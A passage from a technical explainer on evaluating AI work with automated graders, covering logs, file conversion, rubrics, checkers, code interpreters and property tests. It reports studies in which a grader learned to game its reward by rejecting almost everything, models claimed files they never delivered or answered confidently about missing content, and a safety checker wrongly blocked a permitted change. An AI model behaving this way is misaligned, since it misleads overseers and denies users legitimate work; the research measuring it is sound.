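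Different goals don't explain most of the grader's errors, though. Like the grader, the people read the conversation and worked without the reference, but when judging whether the agent had handled the task correctly, they sided with native scoring far more often than with the grader. In the cancelled-flight episode, the log contained the cancellation, but the grader failed to compare it with what the policy allowed.

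Graders can read logs accurately when they have explicit checks to apply. Meyer and colleagues had their grader check, for example, whether the agent had made exactly the expected account changes, in the right order and with the right amounts. In a trial with 744 checks, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with a program on 99.1%. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between two graders and the program, the graders were right in 7 and the program in 8. The program's errors all came from misreading spoken figures, such as mistaking a postal code for a quantity.

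Both methods can make the same mistake, so the 99.1% doesn't measure accuracy. The models and tasks also differ from Im's, so the wording of the checks may not explain the whole contrast. But most of the difficult work went into writing the checks, before the grading began. For the refund question, the equivalent would be to ask the grader whether the program read both the North and South sheets, instead of whether the answer is good.

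Cutting a log short can cause the opposite error. One of Im's safeguards was a model that checked each proposed change before the agent could make it. To save space, it received only the first 800 characters of each message. A customer of the online shop asked for a permitted change to an order, but the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result. The checker rejected the change five times, mostly on the ground that nothing in the conversation confirmed the status, and the system blocked the change. Complete transcripts made little difference to the graders in the main comparison, so the harm depends on whether the cut removes information needed for the decision.

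### Which of the four questions the record answers

A grader with a complete record can determine whether the code ran and, once it finds the relevant line, whether the model reported the output faithfully. A deterministic checker can do much of this if the developer makes the program print its final result under a fixed label.

The record helps less with the third question, whether the program computes what the user asked for. An implausible result, such as a refund rate above 100%, can reveal a fault that is hard to see in the code. But answer B's 20% looks reasonable, so the record adds nothing to what the grader can see in the code.

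The log shows only what the program printed about its inputs, and the model decides what to print. If answer E's program had printed the workbook's sheet names, the log would have shown a North sheet that the program never loaded. A developer can instruct models to print sheet names, row counts and the number of blank cells before calculating anything. This would expose many errors like E's, but it would miss problems that nobody thought to check for, such as a duplicate order or a total row at the bottom of the sheet. To find those, the grader has to look at the workbook itself.

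## What happens when the evidence is in a file the grader cannot open?

A language model reads text and images, so it cannot read the shop's workbook directly. Either a program has to convert the file first, or the grader needs tools to open it. Every conversion leaves something out, and often nobody tells the grader what is missing.

### What each conversion loses

When a person opens a workbook, Excel recalculates the formulas, applies the number formats and keeps hidden or filtered content out of sight. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) points out that a language model normally gets its text from a separate extraction tool. The user and the grader may therefore see different contents.

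Suppose a model answers the refund question with a workbook, `summary.xlsx`, in which one cell shows 25%. The cell may contain a formula that counts refunds and orders, or just the typed number. An image of the sheet looks the same in both cases, so the grader needs to see the cell's contents to tell whether the rate will update when the shop adds orders.

Extracted text can lack values that the user would see. The Python library openpyxl returns either a cell's formula or the result that Excel last saved, and a workbook written by a script often has no saved results. The user would see 25% on opening the file, but a grader reading the saved result would find the cell empty.

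Hidden sheets can reverse a grader's verdict. If the shop had hidden the North sheet, images of the workbook would show only the South's 300 orders. A grader that saw only those images would accept answer E's 30% and reject the correct 25%. Text extraction, by contrast, usually includes hidden sheets.

| Material | What extracted text tends to lose | What images tend to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Charts, colours, and either the formulas or their results | Formulas, hidden sheets, the edges of wide tables |
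| Chart | The plotted data, and often the whole chart | Exact values, which the grader has to estimate by eye |
| PDF | Layout, drawings, and scanned pages if nobody runs text recognition | Small print, and later pages if there is an image limit |
| Program output | Anything beyond a length limit | Anything that has scrolled off the screen |

A long file may not fit within a model's input limits. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes how the firm handles this in GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents. Each model gets the full extracted text and, if it accepts images, pictures of the pages. When there are too many pictures, Artificial Analysis combines up to four pages in one. If there are still too many, it includes pictures only up to a certain page and states in the prompt where they stop. A grader reading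 long files would face the same limits. Without such a notice, it could conclude that a chart on page 80 doesn't exist when the picture of that page was left out.

Better conversions keep more of the original file's information. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) converts each sheet to text that preserves cell positions, values and formulas, and supplies each chart as an image along with its type, labels and source cells.

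A developer can also give the grader the files and tools to open them. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, 88% of which end in a file such as a report or a spreadsheet. The grader, GPT-6 Luna, works in a sandbox where it can turn pages into images and run code on the files.

Their prompt warns about some of the remaining traps, such as formulas without saved results and a Word library whose list of paragraphs omits text inside tables. It also tells the grader to export every sheet as plain text, because a wide sheet can run off the page when converted to PDF. But the export command it supplies writes only the first sheet unless the user adds an option, so a grader that relied on it alone would repeat answer E's mistake.

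How much images matter depends on the files. Singh and colleagues took the image-viewing tool away from Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the models answering the tasks. Its score on their benchmark, which is full of drawings, scans and photographs, fell by 4.6 percentage points. Its score on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office work, didn't change, because most of the relevant information there is in spreadsheets and readable text.

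### Missing inputs and missing deliverables

A grader may lack the file the user supplied or the file the model delivered. Without the shop's `orders.xlsx`, it can read every cell of `summary.xlsx` but cannot verify the 25% rate given there. If it has the orders but not `summary.xlsx`, it can calculate that the rate should be 25%, but cannot check whether the model put that figure in the file, or whether the file exists.

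When a grader lacks an input file, a developer can have someone read the file in advance and write the expected values into a rubric. Singh and colleagues' grader never receives the input files. Experts wrote an average of 71 criteria per task, each stating the value or property to look for, so the grader only needs to check the deliverable against them.

To test this arrangement, three experts graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks, with access to the input files. The grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts, and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts passed. Some false passes occurred because the grader gave credit for a correct value in the file even though the model's stated answer was different. Some false fails occurred because the grader read the code of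 an interactive page without running it.

These results show that a grader can grade without the inputs if experts have already extracted everything it needs, but not that it could have found the values itself. At an error rate of 3.8% per criterion, a task with 71 criteria would still have two or three wrong verdicts. The study concentrated on the more important criteria, so the rate for minor formatting checks may differ.

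A rubric also covers only what its author anticipated. If a model invents a clause in a contract and no criterion mentions that clause, a grader without the contract can't notice. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects, has this problem with citations. Its graders never see the source files, and Artificial Analysis tells them not to fail an item just because they can't check a cited source. They judge whether the citation is present, specific and well formed, so an invented citation can pass. The opposite rule would be worse, since it would fail every accurate citation too.

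For legal work, Artificial Analysis added a separate check against the sources. One grader lists statements in the deliverable that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. A second review of the same documents then confirms or dismisses each suspected error. According to the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, work containing a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric.

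Missing deliverables are easier to detect, because an ordinary program can check whether a file exists. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 frequently promised files that they didn't deliver. In its version of the APEX-Agents benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives the grader a comparison of the file system before and after the model's work, which shows what the model changed.

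The grader may still confuse a description of a file with the file itself. Singh and colleagues save the model's final message as a text file so that the grader can open it with its tools. They warn the grader in its prompt never to treat this saved message as evidence that the model produced a document.

### GDPval's automated grader

The full GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. About two thirds of the tasks come with at least one file. Professionals in each occupation scored the published tasks by reading the request and its files, then ranking unlabelled deliverables from models and a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

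OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5 at high reasoning, to predict which deliverable the professionals would prefer. It can open files and run Python. Patwardhan and colleagues write a preference for the model's deliverable as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. If an expert gives *H* and the grader gives *G*, their agreement on that deliverable is

1 − |*H* − *G*|.

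The average was 65.7% between the grader and the experts, and 70.8% between pairs of experts.

The small gap makes the grader look closer to expert level than it is, because the scale starts well above zero. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, since a tie is never more than half a point from the expert's choice. The experts score up to 21 points above that 50%, and the grader scores up to 16 points above it.

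Agreement also varied by model and was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader was less reliable on capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

A separate run fits this explanation. Inspect Evals' *GDPval* page reports that GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting, scored 47.3% when OpenAI's automated grader compared its work with the human deliverables. Its score on the official leaderboard was 34.6%, counting both wins and ties. But GPT-5 also had different tools in this run than in OpenAI's, so the grader may not account for the whole difference.

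Patwardhan and colleagues list several things the grader can't do:

- It has no internet access, so it can't grade tasks that require it.
- It can run only Python, which rules out three software tasks.
- It lacks some fonts, so a document may look different from what the user would see.
- It transcribes speech poorly and struggles with other sounds.

The agreement figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which were marked ungradable for such reasons. The 65.7% agreement rate therefore covers only the tasks best suited to the grader.

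The experts could open every file, and they disagreed mostly because they were also judging style, structure and relevance, on which professionals differ. GDPval graders make the same kind of judgment when they choose the better of two pieces of work, whereas Singh and colleagues' grader checks whether a stated value is present. Its 96.2% therefore doesn't mean that graders improved by 30 points in a year.

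OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls the grader an experimental service that is "not yet as reliable as expert graders", and OpenAI never presented it as a replacement for people. *GDPval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, still describes the same public service.

The newer grader comes from Artificial Analysis, and version 2.1 was in use in November 2026. For each comparison, it uses GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. That model receives the task, all the supplied files and both submissions. Documents are converted to both text and images. Gemini handles any task with audio or video.

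This removes some of the older grader's limits and reduces the influence of any one model's preferences. Artificial Analysis still had to repair some of the benchmark's Office files before LibreOffice, a free office suite, could open them for conversion. The new grader compares two models instead of comparing a model with a professional, and the published method doesn't give a rate of agreement with human experts. It is therefore unclear how much more accurate the new grader is than the older one.

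### Work that looks right in a screenshot

A model that operates a computer through its screen produces a series of screenshots, which a developer may give to the grader instead of the files. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared grading from screenshots with deterministic checkers, which read saved files, application databases and other records of the application's state. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, and a typical task has about seven checks.

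People judged 120 completed runs. The checkers agreed with the human verdict on 113, and a language-model grader agreed on 95. The grader first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence. It then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could ask for more.

Many of the mistakes the grader missed were tiny on the screen. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to put "alpha" in one cell and "beta" in the next, but typed both words into the first. The text ran across the boundary between the cells, so the sheet looked almost correct. In other runs, an agent applied formatting to the wrong cells or edited a field in a panel that was only partly visible. In tasks that used a terminal, a window for typed commands, the error message was often further up the log, outside the part shown in the screenshot.

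The refund workbook could contain similar hidden faults. A cell on the summary sheet might contain 0.2549 but display 25% because it is formatted to show no decimal places. A picture of the sheet would look the same if the value were 0.25, but a program could read the exact value from the cell.

The comparison favours the checkers in two ways. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with criteria that a program couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the intended boxes. They also repaired the checkers before the comparison. On the same 120 runs, the original checkers agreed with people 85.2% of the time and the repaired ones 94.1%. The grader gave 95 correct verdicts, or 79%, so the original checkers were only about six points ahead.

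Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was wrong on 76 of them. In one case, an agent had correctly tagged three photographs, but the checker marked four of the ten criteria as failed because it looked for the tags in the wrong database. An automatic repair process that used a language model fixed 68 of the 76 faults.

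### Checkers that miss the most important number

A checker reads the exact contents of a file, but it tests only what its author specified. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for office tasks. They work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and training data, and the article recommends the company's own approach.

In one experiment, coding models wrote 603 checkers, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. The most important number was then changed in each of the deliverables for 38 tasks. None of the 38 checkers failed the altered file, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number, but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

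The drops are small because each score averages many checks. Suppose a checker for `summary.xlsx` tests 50 things with equal weight, including the file name, the headings, the order of the rows and the refund rate. A file that gives the refund rate as 52% instead of 25% fails only that test and scores 98%. Singh and colleagues' benchmark has a milder form of this problem. Its criteria have weights from 1 to 5, and in a typical task one criterion with the top weight is worth a little under 3% of the score, although an answer with a wrong key number would often fail other criteria too.

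Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole deliverable if a core fact is wrong and using the detailed score only for the rest. OpenComputer's success rate avoids the averaging problem by requiring every check to pass, but that doesn't fix the 25 checkers that never tested the number properly.

The article also describes some checkers that gave scores over 80% to blank templates or to the original file with no changes. Others looked for certain numbers anywhere in the output, so a model could pass by listing them without building the table. Checkers can also be too strict. In OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, a model that schedules a meeting by a slightly different route can score zero, the same as a model that does nothing.

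Shi and colleagues also criticise a task in that benchmark that scores a long piece of work as either 0 or 1 by comparing it with a reference. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1. Shi and colleagues call this a ranking inversion, but one task is weak evidence, because a stronger model can make a mistake that weaker ones avoid.

The 38 altered files are the most useful evidence in the article, because anyone can see that the checkers' verdicts on them were wrong. But Scale's own pipeline produced those checkers, and handwritten ones may do better or worse. Scale's production language-model grader was also inconsistent, giving three identical copies of one file scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a checker scored all three the same.

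### Confident verdicts about missing content

Ideally, a model that can't see a file would say so. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test in which it removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. So newer models can be much better at noticing a missing image.

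It may be harder to notice that a file is present but unreadable. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to inspect photographs of a road and list any damage missing from a written log. Without its image-viewing tool, Gemini 4 Carbon tried to analyse the photographs with code, for example by printing them as patterns of text characters. One pothole appeared as a dark cluster, but the model didn't recognise it. In every run, it saw no unlisted damage and reported that there was none. Its score on the harder criteria fell from 86.7% to 14.3%.

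These experiments tested models answering questions. Shi and colleagues describe only one case involving a grader. They gave it the reference answer to a financial memo task, after a tool had extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. The grader wrote that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text" but still marked the items about the charts as correct. It gave the reference answer 0.5 overall, so it apparently deducted marks for other items.

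When Shi and colleagues added a model that could read the charts, the reference answer's score rose to 0.98. The new setup also detected a real error in another memo, where a model had drawn a loss as a gain, and scored that memo 0.35.

One memo isn't enough to tell how often graders give credit for content they haven't seen. A developer could measure this by repeating the CharXiv test on graders. The developer would remove a file from the packet, keep the criteria about it, and count how many of those criteria the grader marks as met. Telling the grader it can abstain might lower that number.

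Developers can also test their own conversions before trusting any scores by grading a deliverable they know is correct. If it gets less than full marks, the grader may not be receiving all of it. That test alone isn't enough, since all 603 of Scale's checkers passed it. Developers should also change the key number in a copy and confirm that the copy fails. For the refund task, this means grading one `summary.xlsx` that contains 25% and another that contains 52%.

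## Does letting the grader run code solve the problem?

A grader that has the shop's workbook and an interpreter can count 100 refunds in 400 orders without reading a single row. It alternates between reasoning and running code until it is ready to give a verdict. Xu and colleagues write the record of this loop after *k* rounds as

*s*ₖ = {*r*₁, *c*₁, *o*₁, …, *r*ₖ, *c*ₖ, *o*ₖ},

where each *r* is a piece of reasoning, each *c* is code and each *o* is the result of running it. The grader writes every *r* and *c*, but the interpreter supplies every *o*. This removes most arithmetic slips. The grader still has to choose what to run, and it can choose badly or run nothing.

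Unlike CoSineVerifier, most of the graders in this section have no reference and use the interpreter to find out whether the answer is right.

### Rerun, recompute or test a property

The easiest check is to rerun the answer's own program. For the refund question, this exposes the errors in C and D, because their program prints 0.25 while the prose gives 35% and 28%. It doesn't expose the errors in B or E, because their programs print the same wrong numbers again.

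The grader can instead recompute the rate with its own program. If the program is correct, it prints 0.25 and the grader rejects all four wrong answers. But if the program doesn't set pandas to read every sheet, it gets 30%, and the grader accepts E and rejects A.

A third kind of check tests a property that any correct program must have. The overall refund rate doesn't depend on which sheet holds an order, so the grader can copy the workbook, move one refunded order from the South sheet to the North sheet, and run the answer's program on both versions. A's program prints 0.25 each time. B's result rises from 0.2 to about 0.203, because the two regional rates are now 89/299 and 11/101. E's falls from 0.3 to about 0.298. The grader can tell from these changes that B's and E's programs are wrong, without knowing the right rate.

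| Answer | Rerun its program | Recompute correctly | Move an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 25% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B, 20% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C, 35% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| D, 28% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| E, 30% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

C and D pass the last test because their program is correct and only the reported number is wrong. A grader that both reruns the program and moves an order can distinguish A from the other four.

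Software engineers call this third method metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes it as a way to test software without correct outputs to compare against, by checking relations between several runs instead.

The method depends on choosing a good relation. Doubling every row on both sheets should leave the refund rate unchanged, but B's and E's programs pass that test too. A false relation is worse, and it can sound reasonable. A's program would fail the test "Adding orders to the North sheet lowers the overall rate" if the shop had refunded all the new orders.

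*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) says the method's lasting weakness is where its relations come from, because people often guess them or extract them from examples. It argues that optimisation is a rare exception, since mathematical theory supplies relations that are certain to hold. For example, if the maximum of 3*x* + 2*y* is 10, doubling both coefficients under the same limits must give a maximum of 20.

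Ordinary programs can also check a model's reasoning about code without running the code. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate an agent's explanation into formal statements, then used a logic program to test whether those statements met a set of required conditions. This caught six of the agent's eight wrong judgments about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. The team did not check whether the statements were true of the code, leaving that for later work, so a consistent argument from a false premise could still pass.

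### Hard code, hard arithmetic and easy code

Findeis and colleagues measured how much a code interpreter helps a grader choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. Their system runs only the tools it predicts will help, and if there are none, it returns an ordinary grader's verdict. They ran several ordinary graders with and without this system.

The clearest gain came on 310 pairs of programs for difficult contest problems. Each pair contained a known solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. One grader was GPT-4o with ArenaHard, a detailed prompt that tells the model to write its own answer before judging. It chose the correct program 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them.

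All the ordinary graders did worse than chance, preferring the wrong program in most pairs. This may be because they favour text that resembles their own, and GPT-4 had written every wrong program. Part of the 34-point gain therefore came from removing a bias that lowered scores unusually far on this test.

The interpreter helped much less with 116 school word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. For each problem, graders chose between the correct answer and GPT-4o's wrong one. Graders with the tools chose correctly about 56% of the time, barely distinguishable from chance with so few pairs. GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools did better than every version with tools.

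A likely reason is that the arithmetic in these problems is easy and the hard part is deciding which calculation the question requires. If the grader chooses the wrong calculation, running it in code still gives a wrong answer. The test was also unusually hard for GPT-4o, which had to reject its own mistakes. The result does not extend to all mathematics. On 483 problems from another dataset, RewardMATH, the tools raised accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6% with the ArenaHard prompt, and from 75.4% to 92.8% with a much simpler prompt.

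On easy programming tasks, the tools lowered graders' accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Graders based on GPT-4-class models already got more than 97% of these pairs right, so the tools could correct very few errors, and any misleading test or failed run could introduce a new one.

Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o an interpreter and web search without the rest of their system, but this brought no notable improvement on any of four datasets. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o often did not follow the required output format, so the software could not read its verdict.

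The team reviewed 30 of the full system's errors by hand to find out why it failed. All 30 came from general chat and safety questions, so they are weak evidence about calculations. In nine cases, the system picked the wrong tool. For example, it checked the facts in two replies to a dangerous request when it should have chosen the reply that refused. In 18 cases, the ordinary grader was wrong too, so the tool failed to fix an existing weakness. Six cases had both problems, which leaves nine with other causes.

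### Training a grader to use its interpreter

Xu and colleagues trained small graders to use code through reinforcement learning. They started from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and used about 26,000 examples in which one answer was known to be better. Their system, TIR-Judge, gives the grader this reward after each verdict:

*R* = *R*_c × (0.1 + 0.9*T*).

*R*_c is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. *T* is 1 if the code ran without errors, the grader ran code no more than three times, and the output followed the required format. Otherwise *T* is 0. The reward is therefore 1 for a right verdict when *T* is 1, 0.1 for a right verdict when *T* is 0, and 0 for a wrong verdict. For chat and safety questions, the reward for a right verdict also drops to 0.1 if the grader uses the interpreter at all.

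The rule doesn't check whether the code tested anything relevant. A grader that runs a pointless program and then guesses correctly gets the full reward.

The table gives average accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. The last column gives results for the version of TIR-Judge trained without examples from a stronger model.

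| Grader | No interpreter | Interpreter added | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pairwise | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, pointwise | 60.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, pairwise | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, pointwise | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairwise | 74.8% | 78.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, pointwise | 61.9% | 67.1% | – |

Adding an interpreter to the untrained Qwen3 models barely changed their accuracy in pairwise grading and lowered it in pointwise grading. The 8B model's pointwise accuracy rose from 64.2% to 72.4% on mathematics but fell from 57.4% to 34.0% on instruction following.

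Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on this benchmark without any extra training. Its pairwise accuracy fell on five other benchmarks, while its pointwise accuracy rose slightly on three of them and fell on the other two. The largest pairwise drop was on RewardBench, which includes chat and safety, from 93.4% to 90.1%. On CodeJudgeBench, where an interpreter ought to be most useful, pairwise accuracy fell only slightly, from 66.5% to 66.3%, but pointwise accuracy fell from 53.3% to 47.9%.

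Training improved the Qwen3 models by about 9 to 16 points over the versions without an interpreter, but the gains in the table combine the effect of the interpreter with that of training, which would have helped even without code. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained other graders on the same data with the interpreter switched off. The tool-using graders were more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, so the interpreter itself helped with those tasks. The text-only graders were slightly better on chat and safety.

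Running code helped in one example, where a user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals and containing the letter O at least 40 times. The trained grader wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 Os in the first reply and 60 in the second. The code also found lower-case letters in the second reply, so the grader correctly chose the first. Qwen3-8B, which counted in text instead, found 23 Os in the first reply and 20 in the second, although its own counts for the first add up to 26. It then picked the second reply, partly on the grounds that 20 was more than 23.

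### Rewarding evidence instead of the verdict

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to grade programs written for coding contests. The grader gets the problem and one program, and can run its own tests in a sandbox. If it rejects the program, it has to supply a counterexample, an input on which the program fails.

The team first tried rewarding only correct verdicts. But 85% of the training programs were wrong, so the grader could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. During training, its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate test programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

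In the final scheme, the grader earns only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program. It earns another 0.15 if its code produces a valid input, 0.75 if the program fails on that input, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. Correctly accepting a program earns the full 1.00 without further evidence, because no finite set of tests can prove a program correct. For example, one workbook with two sheets is enough to prove answer E's program wrong, but no number of one-sheet workbooks would show whether it is correct.

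The table shows the accuracy of the verdicts on 900 contest programs. Two thirds of the programs were faulty, so a grader that rejected everything would score about 67%.

| Grader | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no tools | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| The same model with a sandbox | 85.6% | 65.3% |
| The same model after training | 94.2% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 94.8% | 82.4% |

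The sandbox helped the untrained model a lot on the easier problems but barely helped on the harder ones. On those, the best large model without tools scored 90.8%, six points more than the trained grader with its sandbox. A developer may gain more from using a stronger grader than from giving a weak one an interpreter.

An interpreter can also lead a grader to accept more faulty programs. On a separate set of 479 programs, all faulty, the untrained model rejected 87% without tools and 72% with them. Some of this drop may be harmless, because without tools the model may have been rejecting most programs regardless of quality. But a drop is also what we would expect if the grader wrote a few weak tests, saw them pass and accepted the program.

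### Newer graders and broader comparisons

Tools help some recent models and hinder others. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders could tell if long recordings of people using computers matched written instructions. Graders either received the whole recording at once or worked as agents, choosing which screenshots to inspect. Each grader's score was the average of its accuracy on successful recordings and its accuracy on failed ones. On the harder recordings, tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 68.6% to 80.9%, made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. Finding a screenshot and checking a calculation both require the grader to decide where to look, although they are different skills.

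You et al. compared several agentic graders, including tool-using ones, with text-only reasoning models on three benchmarks and found no consistent advantage. TIR-Judge beat the best text-only model in the comparison on RM-Bench, 83.7% to 73.9%, but was slightly behind on JudgeBench, 66.7% to 67.7%. These benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of answers, many of which a grader can judge by reading, so they are a poor test of how much a tool helps when the decisive evidence is in a file.

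A grader that opens the files can still be less accurate than one that reads only the log of the agent's work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared four graders on criteria such as whether a deliverable contained the right value. On one set of tasks, a grader that inspected the files with its own tools was wrong 11.8% of the time, and one that read only the log was wrong 5.9% of the time. On a second set, the rates were 20.8% and 4.3%. The log is enough for many of these criteria because it records the agent writing the value. The log-reading grader made most of its errors where the verdict depended on the state of the finished file.

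Benchmark developers now give current models tools and use them as graders. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of software engineering, GPT-6 Sol reads the agent's transcript, runs its code and, for some tasks, opens the finished application in a browser. The benchmark also runs deterministic checks on 44 of its 60 tasks, but GPT-6 Sol receives their results only as evidence and makes the final decision. In *ShellBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol inspects the submitted files without seeing the reference answer and considers one criterion at a time.

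### A program that fits the past and gets the future wrong

*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tests property checks on computed answers in detail. It studies simulators that language models had written. Each simulator represents a process, such as handling loan applications, and answers what-if questions about it, like "When would this application finish if one worker were absent on the first morning?"

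Developers usually test such a program with a history check, in which they run it on past inputs and compare its output with what happened. But a program can pass this check and still be wrong. In one set of loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One program ignored the recorded times and always assumed a day, so it reproduced the records perfectly. When it was run for a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, its result was a full day too late.

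The team's software, Vouch, assesses whether a program's answer to a particular question is trustworthy without examining the answer itself. A language model first turns the question into a structured change, such as "one technician unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00". Vouch then confirms that the change refers to real workers, cases and times, runs the history check, and finally runs metamorphic tests for that kind of change.

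One question concerned a point in the loan process where each application is assigned to one of two routes by a random number. The records list the number for every application, so anyone with the records can work out which applications would switch routes if the probabilities changed. For example, an application with the number 0.45 might take the first route when that route has a probability of 60%, but the second when the probability drops to 30%.

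The question was when application c0005 would finish if 30% of applications took one route and 70% the other. Six programs by Claude models all returned 47,253 seconds, or about 13 hours, the time in the historical record. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds, or about 57.5 hours. All six had passed the history check. The probabilities never changed in the records, so a program could ignore them and still pass.

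Vouch caught the error by searching the records for the first application that had to switch routes under the new probabilities, which was c0004. A correct program must give c0004 a different path and leave everything before the switch unchanged. None of the six programs changed c0004's path, so Vouch declined their answers without calculating 207,014.

The next table covers 62 programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 7,056 program-question pairs. "Random property tests" change inputs without regard to the question. "Agreement" means trusting an answer if Claude Haiku reaches the same one by reading the records.

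| Check | Share of combinations trusted | Wrong answers trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The program-writing platform's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 |
| Random property tests | 84.9% | 205 |
| Agreement | 66.7% | 33 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

The random tests caught almost nothing that the history check had missed, so the improvement came from choosing tests that fit the question. Almost all of the improvement was on one of the three platforms on which the models built their programs, where 202 wrong answers passed the history check and Vouch stopped them all. On another platform, the programs made no errors for Vouch to catch.

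Vouch also declined 430 of the 6,075 correct answers, or 7.1%. For almost two thirds of these answers, the program had failed the history check. For about a quarter, it had failed a test on some other case or input that didn't affect the question, and for the rest Vouch couldn't find a suitable test.

When the researchers changed the rules of the process by adding one worker to a team, every program failed the history check and Vouch accepted no answers. Agreement still accepted 47.4% of them, with no errors.

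### Graders that had an interpreter and did not use it

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also gave language-model graders a sandbox containing the program, the rules and the records. The graders could run Python for up to eight turns, so they had at least as much opportunity to test the program as Vouch did. The prompt specified the form of the verdict but not how to test the program.

Claude Haiku 5.5 ran the program in only 41.8% of its cases and graded the others by reading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran it in 11 of 50 cases. When Haiku and Vouch were compared on the same 679 answers, with each set to accept the same number, Haiku accepted eight wrong answers and Vouch accepted none.

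The comparison with Vouch is much weaker for Sonnet and three open-weight models, because each graded only 32 to 101 of the answers from programs by Claude models, and at most four of those were wrong. The differences from Vouch were small enough to count as ties. Sonnet, working without the sandbox, trusted 94.1% of its 101 answers and none of the wrong ones, while Vouch trusted 84.2%. But a grader that accepts half of all wrong answers would still reject four out of four about once in 16 tries. The study therefore doesn't show that Vouch is better than a strong grader, or that Sonnet is reliable without running code.

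*AgentV-RL* (2026) tested a mathematics grader that could run Python up to three times per answer. The grader ran it 1.60 times on average when its verdict was right and 1.34 times when its verdict was wrong. It ran no code in at least half of the cases with a wrong verdict. This doesn't prove that more runs would have helped, because the grader may have had less idea what to test on harder problems. Python also accounted for only part of the improvement, since a version without it already did substantially better than the original model by following a more structured checking procedure.

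Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring the grader to run specific checks. For the refund question, they could instruct it to list every sheet, count the rows in each, and calculate the rate from all the sheets before it reads the answer. A log of the grader's own commands would show whether it had done so.

### What running the code leaves open

A grader that runs code can still misread the question in the same way as the model it is grading. "Refund rate", for example, could mean the share of orders refunded or the share of revenue. If the user wants the share of revenue, and both the model and the grader count orders, they will agree on 25% and both will be wrong. The risk is greater when both come from the same family of models. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, where Claude models wrote many of the programs and also helped write the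 code behind the reference answers. Several independent checks agreed with the references, which makes a shared misreading unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

**Missing data.** If a developer saves only the first sheet of the workbook for the grader, rerunning and recomputing will both give 30%. The grader will reject A and accept E on what looks like strong evidence. Before trusting a recomputed number, someone has to confirm that the grader received the same files as the model.

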